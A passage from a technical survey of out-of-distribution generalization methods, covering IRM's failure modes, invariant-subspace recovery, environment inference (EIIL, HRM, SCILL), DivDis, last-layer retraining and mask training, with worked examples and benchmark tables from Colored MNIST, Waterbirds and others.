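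With 100 environmental features whose noise has standard deviation 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its mean. If the balls have radius 14.1, their bound implies that at most four training examples in a million fall outside. IRM's penalty for non-invariance is therefore tiny, while the ordinary loss on those few examples is lower than an invariant predictor's. If there are three training environments and a new one has its mean at least 20 units from the centre of every ball, the geometric argument in their proof implies that fewer than one test example in ten million lands inside a ball. The model, which is invariant on practically all its training data, is therefore equivalent to ERM on practically all its test data. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the model's accuracy falls to a few per cent at most.

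This proves that such a model can score well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. The construction also needs environments that are far apart. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that its environments barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. In Colored MNIST, every combination of digit and colour occurs in both training environments. Reversing the colours changes how often each combination occurs but creates no new ones, so there is no separate region where a representation could behave differently.

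When new environments bring new combinations of features, the training environments have to at least approximately cover the range of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to work just as well in that case, though they don't prove it. The need for coverage also weakens the distinction between varied training data and target data. A hospital with an unusual stain wouldn't have to supply its own slides, but the training set would need slides from somewhere that uses a similar one.

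### Methods that need fewer environments

The linear threshold is a fact about IRM's objective, and other methods can learn more from the same environments. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same linear data model but find the invariant features directly. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. Compute the average input for one class in each environment.
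2. Find the directions in which these averages differ. Only environmental features can cause the differences, because the invariant features have the same average everywhere.
3. Remove those directions from the input.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on what remains.

Like IRM, the algorithm needs $d_e+1$ environments, because $d_e+1$ points are the fewest that can differ in $d_e$ independent directions. Unlike IRM, it doesn't have to solve a difficult optimization problem, so its guarantee applies to what it actually computes.

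Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments. It compares covariances, which describe how the features vary within a class. If the input is $x=Az_c+Bz_e$, the covariance within a class in environment $e$ is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top$. Subtracting one environment's covariance from the other's gives

$$\Delta\Sigma=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top .$$

The invariant part cancels, and the remainder gives all the environmental directions at once, however many there are. In the tumour example, the noise in darkness and brightness would have to be larger in one hospital than in the other.

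IRM can fail on the same data where this algorithm succeeds, so two labelled environments can contain enough information even when $d_e$ is large. ISR-Cov does not depend on how the averages differ, but it requires the variance of every environmental feature to change between the two environments and the variance of every invariant feature to stay the same. If the variance of scanner brightness were the same in both hospitals, ISR-Cov would keep brightness as though it were invariant.

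Having more classes can reduce the number of environments needed. If there are $k$ classes whose averages move independently, each additional environment supplies $k$ new directions, so about $d_e/k+1$ environments are enough, where $d_e$ is the number of environmental features. With 100 environmental features and 10 classes, 11 environments are enough instead of 101. All these guarantees assume unlimited data and linear mixing. On real images and text, Wang and colleagues apply the algorithms to the features of an already trained network. They report better accuracy on the worst group but have no proof for this setting.

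Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ask whether ERM's failures come from poor features or from the final linear layer that uses them. They trained networks with ERM on several domains, froze the features, and then retrained only the final layer with labelled examples from the test domain included. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It usually came close to the accuracy of a network trained on all the domains from the start, but fell about 5 points short on a few domains. Retraining the final layer worked much less well on features that had not been trained on the source domains. This suggests that the features were mostly good enough and that a small amount of labelled data from the test domain could be very valuable for training the final layer.

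Their method, DARE, is meant to improve the last step without that data. It keeps features that vary across domains, rescales each training domain's features so that all the domains have the same covariance, and fits one linear classifier to the rescaled data. A constraint makes the classifier give equal probability to every class at each domain's average point, so that a shift in the average should not affect predictions. DARE also has to rescale the features in a new domain, whose covariance is unknown. The basic version uses the average of the training domains' adjustments, so it needs no data from that domain. A variant estimates the covariance from unlabelled test examples once they arrive, drops the constraint, and requires no retraining.

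DARE's guarantee is narrower than the one IRM was designed to provide. DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error over a set of shifts that can be arbitrarily large in directions where the training environments vary, but only limited in new directions. But its error approaches that minimum gradually as environments are added, whereas IRM's guarantee holds only once the number of environments passes a threshold.

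### Randomly sampled domains

The results so far concern protection against new environments that may be very different from the training ones. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) instead assumes that training and future domains are drawn at random from the same source. The learner has to find a model whose error is at most $\tau$ on most future domains. The only structural assumption is that some available model has an error comfortably below $\tau$ on every domain.

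The number of training domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, $g$. For an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$, a set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some available model has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in the first part and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. When $g$ is large, good performance on some domains reveals little about performance on the others.

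Their algorithm picks the model whose worst error on any training domain is smallest, so it needs to know which domain each example came from. With $n$ training domains, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of future domains on which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most on the order of

$$\frac{g\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter error threshold, shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. Also, $g$ is provably never much larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of a model class's complexity, so any class that is learnable from a single distribution is also learnable in this sense.

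Pooling the domains can fail here. Dwork and colleagues compare a model that has 30% error on every domain with one that has no errors on half the domains and 50% error on the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, so ERM selects it even though it's useless on half the domains.

Colored MNIST shows how this guarantee differs from protection against any shift. Suppose $\tau$ is 30% and the only available models are one that uses shape, with a 25% error in every domain, and one that uses colour. Two models can't produce the four patterns needed to shatter a pair of domains, so $g$ is at most 1. Suppose also that nine in ten domains have the wrong colour in 10% to 20% of images, and the rest, the reversed domains, have it in 90%. If the training sample contains no reversed domain, the algorithm picks colour, whose worst training error is at most 20%. If it contains at least one,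 the algorithm picks shape. A sample of 29 training domains has a 95% chance of including one.

If only one domain in a thousand were reversed, a sample of 29 would include a reversed domain about 3% of the time. The algorithm would usually pick colour and then fail badly on the reversed domains, but the guarantee would still hold because they make up just 0.1% of the source. That may be enough for a developer who expects new hospitals to resemble a random draw of existing ones, but it offers no protection against a hospital unlike any in the sample.

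IRM is meant to use the difference between training environments where colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time to protect against one where it is wrong 90% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with minimizing the worst training error. They show that, under technical conditions, minimizing the worst error amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, so it generalizes to environments between the training ones but not beyond them.

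### Whether larger shifts help ordinary training

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) look to the training data to explain Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's strong results with ERM. They argue that when training environments differ strongly from one another, any learner, including ERM, approaches an invariant predictor. If they were right, collecting very different environments could remove the need for an invariant method.

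Their main theorem measures the difference between two domains by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. It assumes that no pair among the $E$ training domains has a divergence above some limit, here $\kappa$. The theorem then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of domains on which a learned model is far from the correct labelling function is at most

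$$1-\frac{\kappa+\log 2}{\log(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}} .$$

The bound decreases as $\kappa$ grows, which Zheng and Teng interpret as evidence that shift helps. But $\kappa$ is only an upper limit on the shift, and identical domains satisfy any upper limit. With 101 domains and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.97 for $\kappa$ near zero and 0.12 for the largest $\kappa$ the theorem permits. Both figures apply even if all 101 domains are identical. The bound therefore can't show that shift is necessary, or even that it helps.

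The first part of the formula also looks like Fano's inequality, a standard result about telling several distributions apart. Fano-type results normally give a lower bound on error. If the distributions are similar, every method must often guess wrong. As the distributions become more different, the lower bound falls, which makes a good method possible but doesn't ensure that a given method is good. Zheng and Teng instead use the expression as an upper bound on error. They state it for any estimate, whatever the learning algorithm or the number of examples. This guarantee of low error is hard to believe, because it would seem to cover even a model that ignores its training data.

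Zheng and Teng's experiments are more informative, but the results have another explanation. They trained models on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested both on an environment where the colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time.

| | Wrong colour in 10% and 20% | Wrong colour in 10% and 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between the training environments | 10 points | 40 points |
| Colour matches the label in the pooled data | 85% | 70% |
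| Shape matches the label | 75% | 75% |
| ERM's test accuracy | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM's test accuracy | 15.2% | 57.4% |

Results were better with the wider gap. But the wider gap also weakens colour in the pooled data, because colour carries no information about the label in an environment where it is wrong half the time. With equal amounts of data from each environment, colour matches the label 85% of the time in the first version and 70% in the second, while shape matches it 75% of the time. An ideal classifier trained on the pooled data would therefore follow colour in the first version and shape in the second. The real network improved only partway, perhaps because it was poor at reading shapes. Even a network trained on greyscale images reached only about 65% accuracy, below the 70% achievable from colour.

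ERM never uses the environment labels. Pooling the 10% and 50% environments gives the same distribution as a single environment where the colour is wrong 30% of the time, so ERM should do equally well when trained on that single environment, which contains no shift. Environments with wrong-colour rates of 0% and 30% are three times as far apart as those with rates of 10% and 20%, but the pooled data is the same, so ERM would gain nothing from the larger difference.

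Zheng and Teng also kept one environment at 10% and gradually raised the rate in the other. ERM's test accuracy rose from 28% to 56%. Each increase both widened the gap between the environments and weakened the pooled correlation, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations. Changing the gap while holding the average rate fixed could separate them.

Their regression example has the same problem. It predicts a target from a cause and an effect of the target, and the ideal weight on the effect is zero. If the noise in the target has variance 1 and the noise in the effect has variance $c$, a regression in one domain puts a weight of $1/(1+c)$ on the effect. They compare three domains, where $c$ is 1, 2 and 3, to thirty domains, where $c$ runs from 1 to 30. Their approximation averages this weight over domains, and the average falls from 0.36 to 0.10. But a single domain with $c=30$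 would give a weight of 0.03, because the extra noise makes the effect less useful for prediction whether or not the domains differ.

IRM uses the environment labels, so a wider gap could help it directly, and its 57.4% in the second version is consistent with that. Its 15.2% in the first version is well below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported with the same colour rates, which suggests the penalty had little effect in Zheng and Teng's runs.

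### When suitable data is not enough

Even with enough sufficiently varied environments, a method can fail because its penalty is weaker than the condition it is meant to enforce. Full IRM compares the classifier with alternatives of any form, but the practical version only checks whether rescaling the outputs would help. Kamath and colleagues show that this simplification can matter on a problem almost identical to Colored MNIST.

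Their example reduces an image to its shape and colour. Shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time, and colour gives the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The model outputs a number between $-1$ and $1$, and its loss is half the squared distance from the label. Full IRM finds the predictor that uses shape alone, so two environments suffice in principle. The table gives the losses, including those in a test environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

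| Method | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM does worse than ERM on the test. To see why, let $a$ be the strength of the model's output when shape and colour agree, and $b$ its strength, in the direction of shape, when they disagree. In an environment where colour is wrong with probability $\beta$, rescaling the output brings no improvement when

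$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b .$$

Shape alone satisfies this with $a=b=0.8$. So does a model with $a\approx0.956$ and $b\approx0.294$, which uses colour, since it's much more confident when colour and shape agree. That model is slightly too confident when they agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Multiplying all its outputs by one number can't correct both errors, and they cancel in the penalty. Full IRM excludes the model because a more flexible classifier could correct the errors separately.

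The equation is linear in $\beta$, so a model that satisfies it at two colour rates satisfies it at every rate. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments of this kind wouldn't help. Practical IRM selects the model that uses colour because its training loss is lower.

However, the failure is in the predictors' confidence. All three predictors in the table choose labels by shape, so all three are right 90% of the time even in the test environment. The failure also depends on how noisy the labels are. Repeating the algebra with other noise rates shows that, for this loss, the false solution exists only if shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is wrong 25% of the time, and practical IRM finds the invariant predictor in the two-fact version of that problem.

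Finite samples also cause problems. Kamath and colleagues point out that a predictor that is exactly invariant in the underlying distributions may not be invariant in samples drawn from them. Conversely, a large network can appear invariant in the training samples without being invariant in the underlying distributions, because it can fit every training label perfectly, including the wrong ones. With the squared loss, rescaling the output of such a network can't reduce its training loss, so its penalty is zero in every training environment, whichever features it uses.

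## Experiments without labelled environments

Lin and colleagues' theorem rules out finding invariant features from pooled data alone, so a method that works without environment labels needs another source of information. Researchers have tried inferring environments from an ordinary model's errors, using unlabelled data from the target environment, and using a small labelled set in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label.

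Many of the experiments use Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. The rarest combination, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and papers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which would be zero for a model that relied only on the background.

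### Environments inferred from a model's errors

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, introduced EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and search for the division of the training data into two environments that makes its IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariant method, using the inferred division as environment labels.

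In the second step, each training example $i$ gets its own adjustable number $q_i(e)$, its share in environment $e$. With $N$ examples, loss $\ell$ and reference model $\Phi$, the search maximizes

$$\sum_e\Bigl\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\bigl(w\cdot\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)\Bigr\| .$$

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only colour on Colored MNIST, the division that most violates invariance puts every image whose colour matches its label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, compared with 90% and 80% in the original environments. For the colour-only model with 85% confidence described earlier, the squared penalty, with losses averaged within each environment, rises from about 0.015 to about 2.2. Shape still matches the label 75%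 of the time in both environments, so a model that uses only shape has no penalty.

This explains how EIIL can do better than IRM trained with the true environment labels. The table gives results on three datasets. The last column shows a method that had the true labels (IRM on Colored MNIST, group DRO on the other two). Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

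| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| CivilComments, average | 92.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments in which a model must detect toxicity. EIIL used group DRO in its third step on both CivilComments and Waterbirds, so only its Colored MNIST result tests an invariance penalty on inferred environments. The CivilComments and Waterbirds results show that inferred groups can be good enough for reweighting. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the images in which the bird and background don't match into the same inferred environment.

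EIIL still depends on information that isn't obvious from its inputs, because its reference model has to rely on the spurious feature, as its failure on MCOLOR showed. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed, because the reference model had learned shape. EIIL worked at every noise level when Creager and colleagues used a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model, but writing that classifier requires knowing in advance that colour is the spurious feature.

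On Waterbirds, they trained the reference model for only one pass through the data, because a fully trained one worked less well. They suspect that networks learn easy features, such as background colour, first. Stopping early therefore assumes that the dataset's spurious feature is easier to learn than its invariant one, and it would fail if the reverse were true. They suggest choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift, which would require collecting shifted data for model selection.

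EIIL also needs examples that contradict the spurious feature. If every landbird in the training set were on land and every waterbird on water, a model that used the background would make no errors, and EIIL would have no second environment to infer.

Finally, the experiments used group labels or earlier tuning to choose settings. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the identities mentioned in each comment. On Colored MNIST, they reused IRM's published settings. They describe their results as optimistic because the researchers who chose those settings had some validation data.

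### Coarse environments that hide a spurious feature

Even correct environment labels can be too coarse. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, give an example with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has a background (water or grass) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric), and four underlying sources combine them differently:

| Source | Cats | Dogs |
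| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Water, Irma | Grass, Eric |
| 2 | Grass, Eric | Water, Irma |
| 3 | Water, Eric | Grass, Irma |
| 4 | Grass, Irma | Water, Eric |

Suppose the training data has two labelled environments. Environment A takes 90% of its photographs from source 1 and 10% from source 2, and environment B takes 90% from source 3 and 10% from source 4. Irma signed 90% of the cat pictures in A but only 10% in B, so comparing the environments shows that the signature is spurious. But 90% of cats are in water in both A and B, so the background passes the test for invariance, although its correlation with cats could reverse in a new environment.

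Dividing A into sources 1 and 2 solves the problem, because every cat is in water in source 1 and none is in source 2. This difference was already in the data, but the coarse labels did not show it. Adding a third environment with the same 90% rate would not help with the background. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a new environment rules out nothing if the current predictor's features have the same relation to the label there.

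Finding a better division is circular. The learner needs to know which features vary in order to divide the data, and needs a division in order to find out which features vary. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) alternates between the two:

1. Treat all the features as varying. Cluster the examples by how those features relate to the label, with each cluster having its own prediction function.
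2. Use the clusters as environments. Learn a mask that gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty when the gradient of the loss differs between environments.
3. Treat the features that the mask leaves out as the varying ones, cluster again using only those, and repeat.

A better mask gives a cleaner set of varying features, which should produce a more useful division in the next round. But a bad first division could reinforce itself. The method relies on added assumptions, as Lin and colleagues' theorem requires. The clustering assumes that within each cluster the label is a function of the features plus Gaussian noise of fixed width. HRM also assumes that the relation between the varying features and the label can change arbitrarily between environments. This version selects from a list of separate features, so it doesn't apply directly to image pixels.

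### When inferred groups fail

EIIL can fail even if the reference model relies entirely on spurious features. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) identifies two conditions that inferred groups must meet.

The first is that every spurious feature's relation to the label must change between groups. They prove that EIIL's division into majority and minority examples can violate this when there are two spurious features. For example, suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time, a small patch in the image matches it 80% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. A reference model that uses both follows colour whenever they disagree, because colour is more reliable. Its errors are therefore exactly the examples where colour is wrong, so splitting the data by those errors separates it only by whether colour matches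 the label. The patch still matches the label 80% of the time in both groups, so an invariant learner can keep using it.

The second condition is that the groups have the same proportions of each label. On MultiNLI, a dataset for deciding how one sentence relates to another, Chen, Xiong and colleagues found that EIIL's two groups had 2.87 and 0.17 examples of one label for every example of the other. This imbalance makes even an invariant feature appear to vary between groups. Suppose a feature indicates the correct label 75% of the time, whichever label is correct. When it indicates the first label, that label is correct about 90% of the time in one group and 34% in the other. A penalty for such differences would push the model away from the invariant feature.

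They tested the first condition on a version of MNIST with a misleading colour and a misleading patch. An ideal classifier that uses shape would have 75% accuracy. They also built SCILL, a method that sorts examples by the reference model's output and keeps dividing them until that output no longer predicts the label within a group. It then reweights the examples so that all groups have the same label proportions. The table gives test accuracy with the IRM penalty (except for ERM, which has none).

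| Method | Settings chosen on data like the training set | Settings chosen on data like the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Exact majority/minority division | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |

EIIL did no better than ERM unless its settings were chosen with data from the test distribution. The third row uses the true majority and minority examples, so the failure there comes from the division itself, which doesn't contain enough information, and not from errors in the reference model. For SCILL, Chen, Xiong and colleagues also tried a rule that compares accuracy across the inferred groups. It again gave 67.5% without using test data.

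On real text the differences were smaller. The models were trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a dataset in which two sentences can share most of their words without one implying the other. When settings were chosen on data like the training set, ERM reached 64.9% (with a spread of 3 points between runs), EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. Both EIIL and SCILL used a reference model trained on hand-crafted features of sentence structure, so whoever designed the features already had a good idea of what the shortcut was. SCILL removes some of EIIL's problems, but its guarantee still requires a reference model that uses only spurious features.

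### Classifiers that disagree on unlabelled target data

Another approach is to learn several classifiers and choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the cow and camel example, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background are then both perfect on the training data. They would predict different labels for a photograph of a cow in the desert, so the photograph would distinguish them even before anyone labels it.

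Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, or heads, that share the same features. It needs labelled source data, unlabelled target data and, by default, 16 target labels. In the first stage, the heads $f_1,\dots,f_N$ minimize

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{source}}(f_i)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i;f_j)\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the source labels. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. The third, which is optional, keeps the proportions of each head's predicted labels close to expected values, so that no head gives nearly every target image the same label.

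Penalizing agreement alone would not be enough, because one head could use the background and another could give the opposite answer on every target image, so both would rely on the same feature. Their mutual information would be high (one bit if the classes are balanced), since each answer determines the other. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the background have zero mutual information if animals and backgrounds are mixed independently in the target data.

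In the second stage, DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads disagree about them, obtains labels for the top 16, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Choosing images this way reduces the number of labels needed, because when two heads disagree in a two-class problem, exactly one is right. With randomly chosen images, Lee and colleagues' bound would require 98 labels to pick the better of two heads with 95% confidence if their error rates differ by 30 percentage points. In one experiment, a single label chosen by disagreement was enough.

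Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on standard datasets after removing every training example that contradicted the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training data with all minority examples removed | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA, mouth open (spurious feature: lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
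| CelebA, wavy hair (spurious feature: high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |

This is strong evidence that a method can work with no minority examples in the labelled training data, though DivDis did worse than both alternatives in the last row. However, the comparison doesn't show that DivDis makes better use of the same data, because ERM and group DRO had no target data and were expected to fail. In a closer comparison, Lee and colleagues gave a few labelled target images to ERM and to a method that retrains only a network's last layer. DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128 labels, but it also had the unlabelled images, which the other two did not use.

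DivDis works best when those unlabelled images contain the combinations missing from the training data. The Waterbirds images came from the validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. If the background matched the bird in 95% of target images, as in the original training set, the correct pair of heads would share about 0.7 bits of information (with balanced classes), and the penalty would discourage DivDis from learning that pair.

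Lee and colleagues used extra annotations to create this difference in a test on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and some patients already had a chest drain, which treats the condition. The researchers sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required knowing which images did. On patients without a drain, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with their method, a small gain given the extra information.

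DivDis did better on the hospital slides in Camelyon17, with 90.4% accuracy on a hospital absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods using unlabelled data. DivDis had access to about 600,000 unlabelled patches, which Lee and colleagues call target data. However, they used the official unlabelled validation set, which suggests the patches came from the validation hospital, not the test hospital. If so, this result depended on unlabelled data from a shifted environment, but not from the target environment.

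The number of heads is another assumption. Lee and colleagues built images from four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head for the hardest picture, a car or truck, was right 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model trained directly for that picture reached 68.7%. The 16 labels can't help if none of the heads has learned the right feature.

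### Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ERM often learns the right features but gives them too little weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had learned to recognize the birds but usually classified images by the background when the two conflicted.

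Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore changes only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original training data.
2. Discard the last layer, which combines the features into a prediction.
3. Fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers from every group, and average the results over ten random balanced subsets.

On Waterbirds, the third step used about 500 held-out images. In the table, ERM and the retrained network differ only in the last layer, and group DRO used group labels for the whole training set. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

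| Dataset | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair (spurious feature: gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The gains came at some cost in average accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. (These averages weight each group by its share of the training data.)

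ERM's 74.9% on Waterbirds is much higher than the 60.3% in the EIIL experiments, so gains in different papers are hard to compare. EIIL's 78.7% would be only about 4 points above the higher baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% when they changed ordinary training settings. After last-layer retraining, it ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%.

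The balanced set is out-of-distribution training data, because the background matches the bird half the time, compared with 95% in the original training set. It is very close to labelled target data, since the Waterbirds validation and test sets both balance the backgrounds within each kind of bird. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the retraining step requires a small dataset "unaffected by spurious features". Assembling one requires identifying the spurious feature and labelling it.

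The data used to train the features needn't contain any minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues removed them before training the features, then retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the full training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. Keeping the minority examples in the first stage gave 90.2% and 80.7%, which was worse on CelebA. They attribute this drop to the network producing different features for images it has already trained on than for new ones, so a last layer fitted to those images transfers less well. They recommend using held-out data for the balanced set.

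It is less clear how much of the success comes from ERM's features. All the Waterbirds figures above come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without this pretraining, last-layer retraining reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, though it still reached 85.0% on the much larger CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained all layers of the ImageNet network on the balanced Waterbirds images alone. This gave 89.3%, less than 4 points below their full method. On this dataset, most of the gain over ERM seems to come from pretraining combined with about 500 balanced images.

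Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. When a simple spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the label and the invariant one is much harder to learn, the network may represent the invariant feature poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this in images that combined an easy digit with a car or truck. On a five-class coloured-digit task where the features differed less in difficulty, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3% under perfect correlation. A network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%.

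Some useful information may also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrain a classifier on selected features from every layer and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Their method changes which features the classifier can use, but the classifier still needs information about which ones are spurious.

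### Group labels used for tuning

A method can avoid group labels in training and still depend on them when developers choose its settings. Lee and colleagues compared methods' worst-group accuracy under two ways of choosing settings: by worst-group accuracy, which needs group labels, and by average accuracy, which doesn't. Their comparison included learning from failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. They took the figures for LfF and JTT from earlier work.

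| Dataset and tuning measure | LfF | JTT | DivDis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 78.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 44.1% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 77.2% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 24.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

LfF and JTT don't use group labels for training, but both lost between 24 and 53 points when they were tuned without them. DivDis lost at most 5 points, though on CelebA it did much worse than the other two did when tuned with group labels. Its settings also seem easier to choose without shifted data. In Lee and colleagues' tests, settings that gave high accuracy on held-out source data also tended to give high worst-group accuracy on the target data.

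Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly all methods for spurious correlations use group labels for tuning, including those that don't train on them. They argue that developers who have these labels should also train on them. Their own method fits the last layer on half of the group-labelled validation set, uses the other half to choose its only hyperparameter, and then refits the layer on the whole set.

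## Experiments that search a trained network for stable parts

Last-layer retraining changes only the final layer, whereas mask training can switch off individual weights anywhere in the network. Researchers use mask training because a network that relies on a shortcut may also contain a subnetwork that doesn't, and removing the right weights would isolate it. The experiments give much better evidence that such subnetworks exist than that developers can find them without shifted data.

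### How mask training works

Mask training freezes the weights $W$ of a trained network and trains only a mask $m$, which has an entry of 1 for each weight it keeps and 0 for each weight it removes. The masked network computes $f(x;\,m\odot W)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry.

The difficulty is that gradient-based training works by small adjustments, and no small adjustment turns a 0 into a 1. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, handle this by keeping a real number $\hat m$ behind each mask entry:

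1. Set the entry to 1 if $\hat m$ is at least some threshold $\phi$, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Run the masked network on a batch of examples and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the entry.
3. Move $\hat m$ against that gradient, as if the threshold were not there.

A weight's $\hat m$ drops when reducing that weight's contribution would lower the loss, and the weight switches off once $\hat m$ falls below the threshold $\phi$. In the main set-up, $\hat m$ starts at 0 for the weights closest to zero and at 0.02 for the others, while $\phi$ starts at 0.01. The program then adjusts $\phi$ from time to time to keep a fixed fraction of the weights, called the sparsity, switched off.

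*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) introduced learned binary masks to find which weights carry out a particular function. Many later papers use a probabilistic version, which learns a score for each weight that sets the probability of keeping it. A penalty pushes the scores down, and the weights whose final probability is above one half are kept. To get usable gradients, training replaces the mask's random zeros and ones with values in between. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a variant that draws a value between 0 and 1, stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result back to between 0 and 1, so that many draws land exactly on 0 or 1.

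Which weights the search keeps depends on the examples used to compute the loss. If the background predicts the label in those examples, keeping the weights that detect the background lowers the loss.

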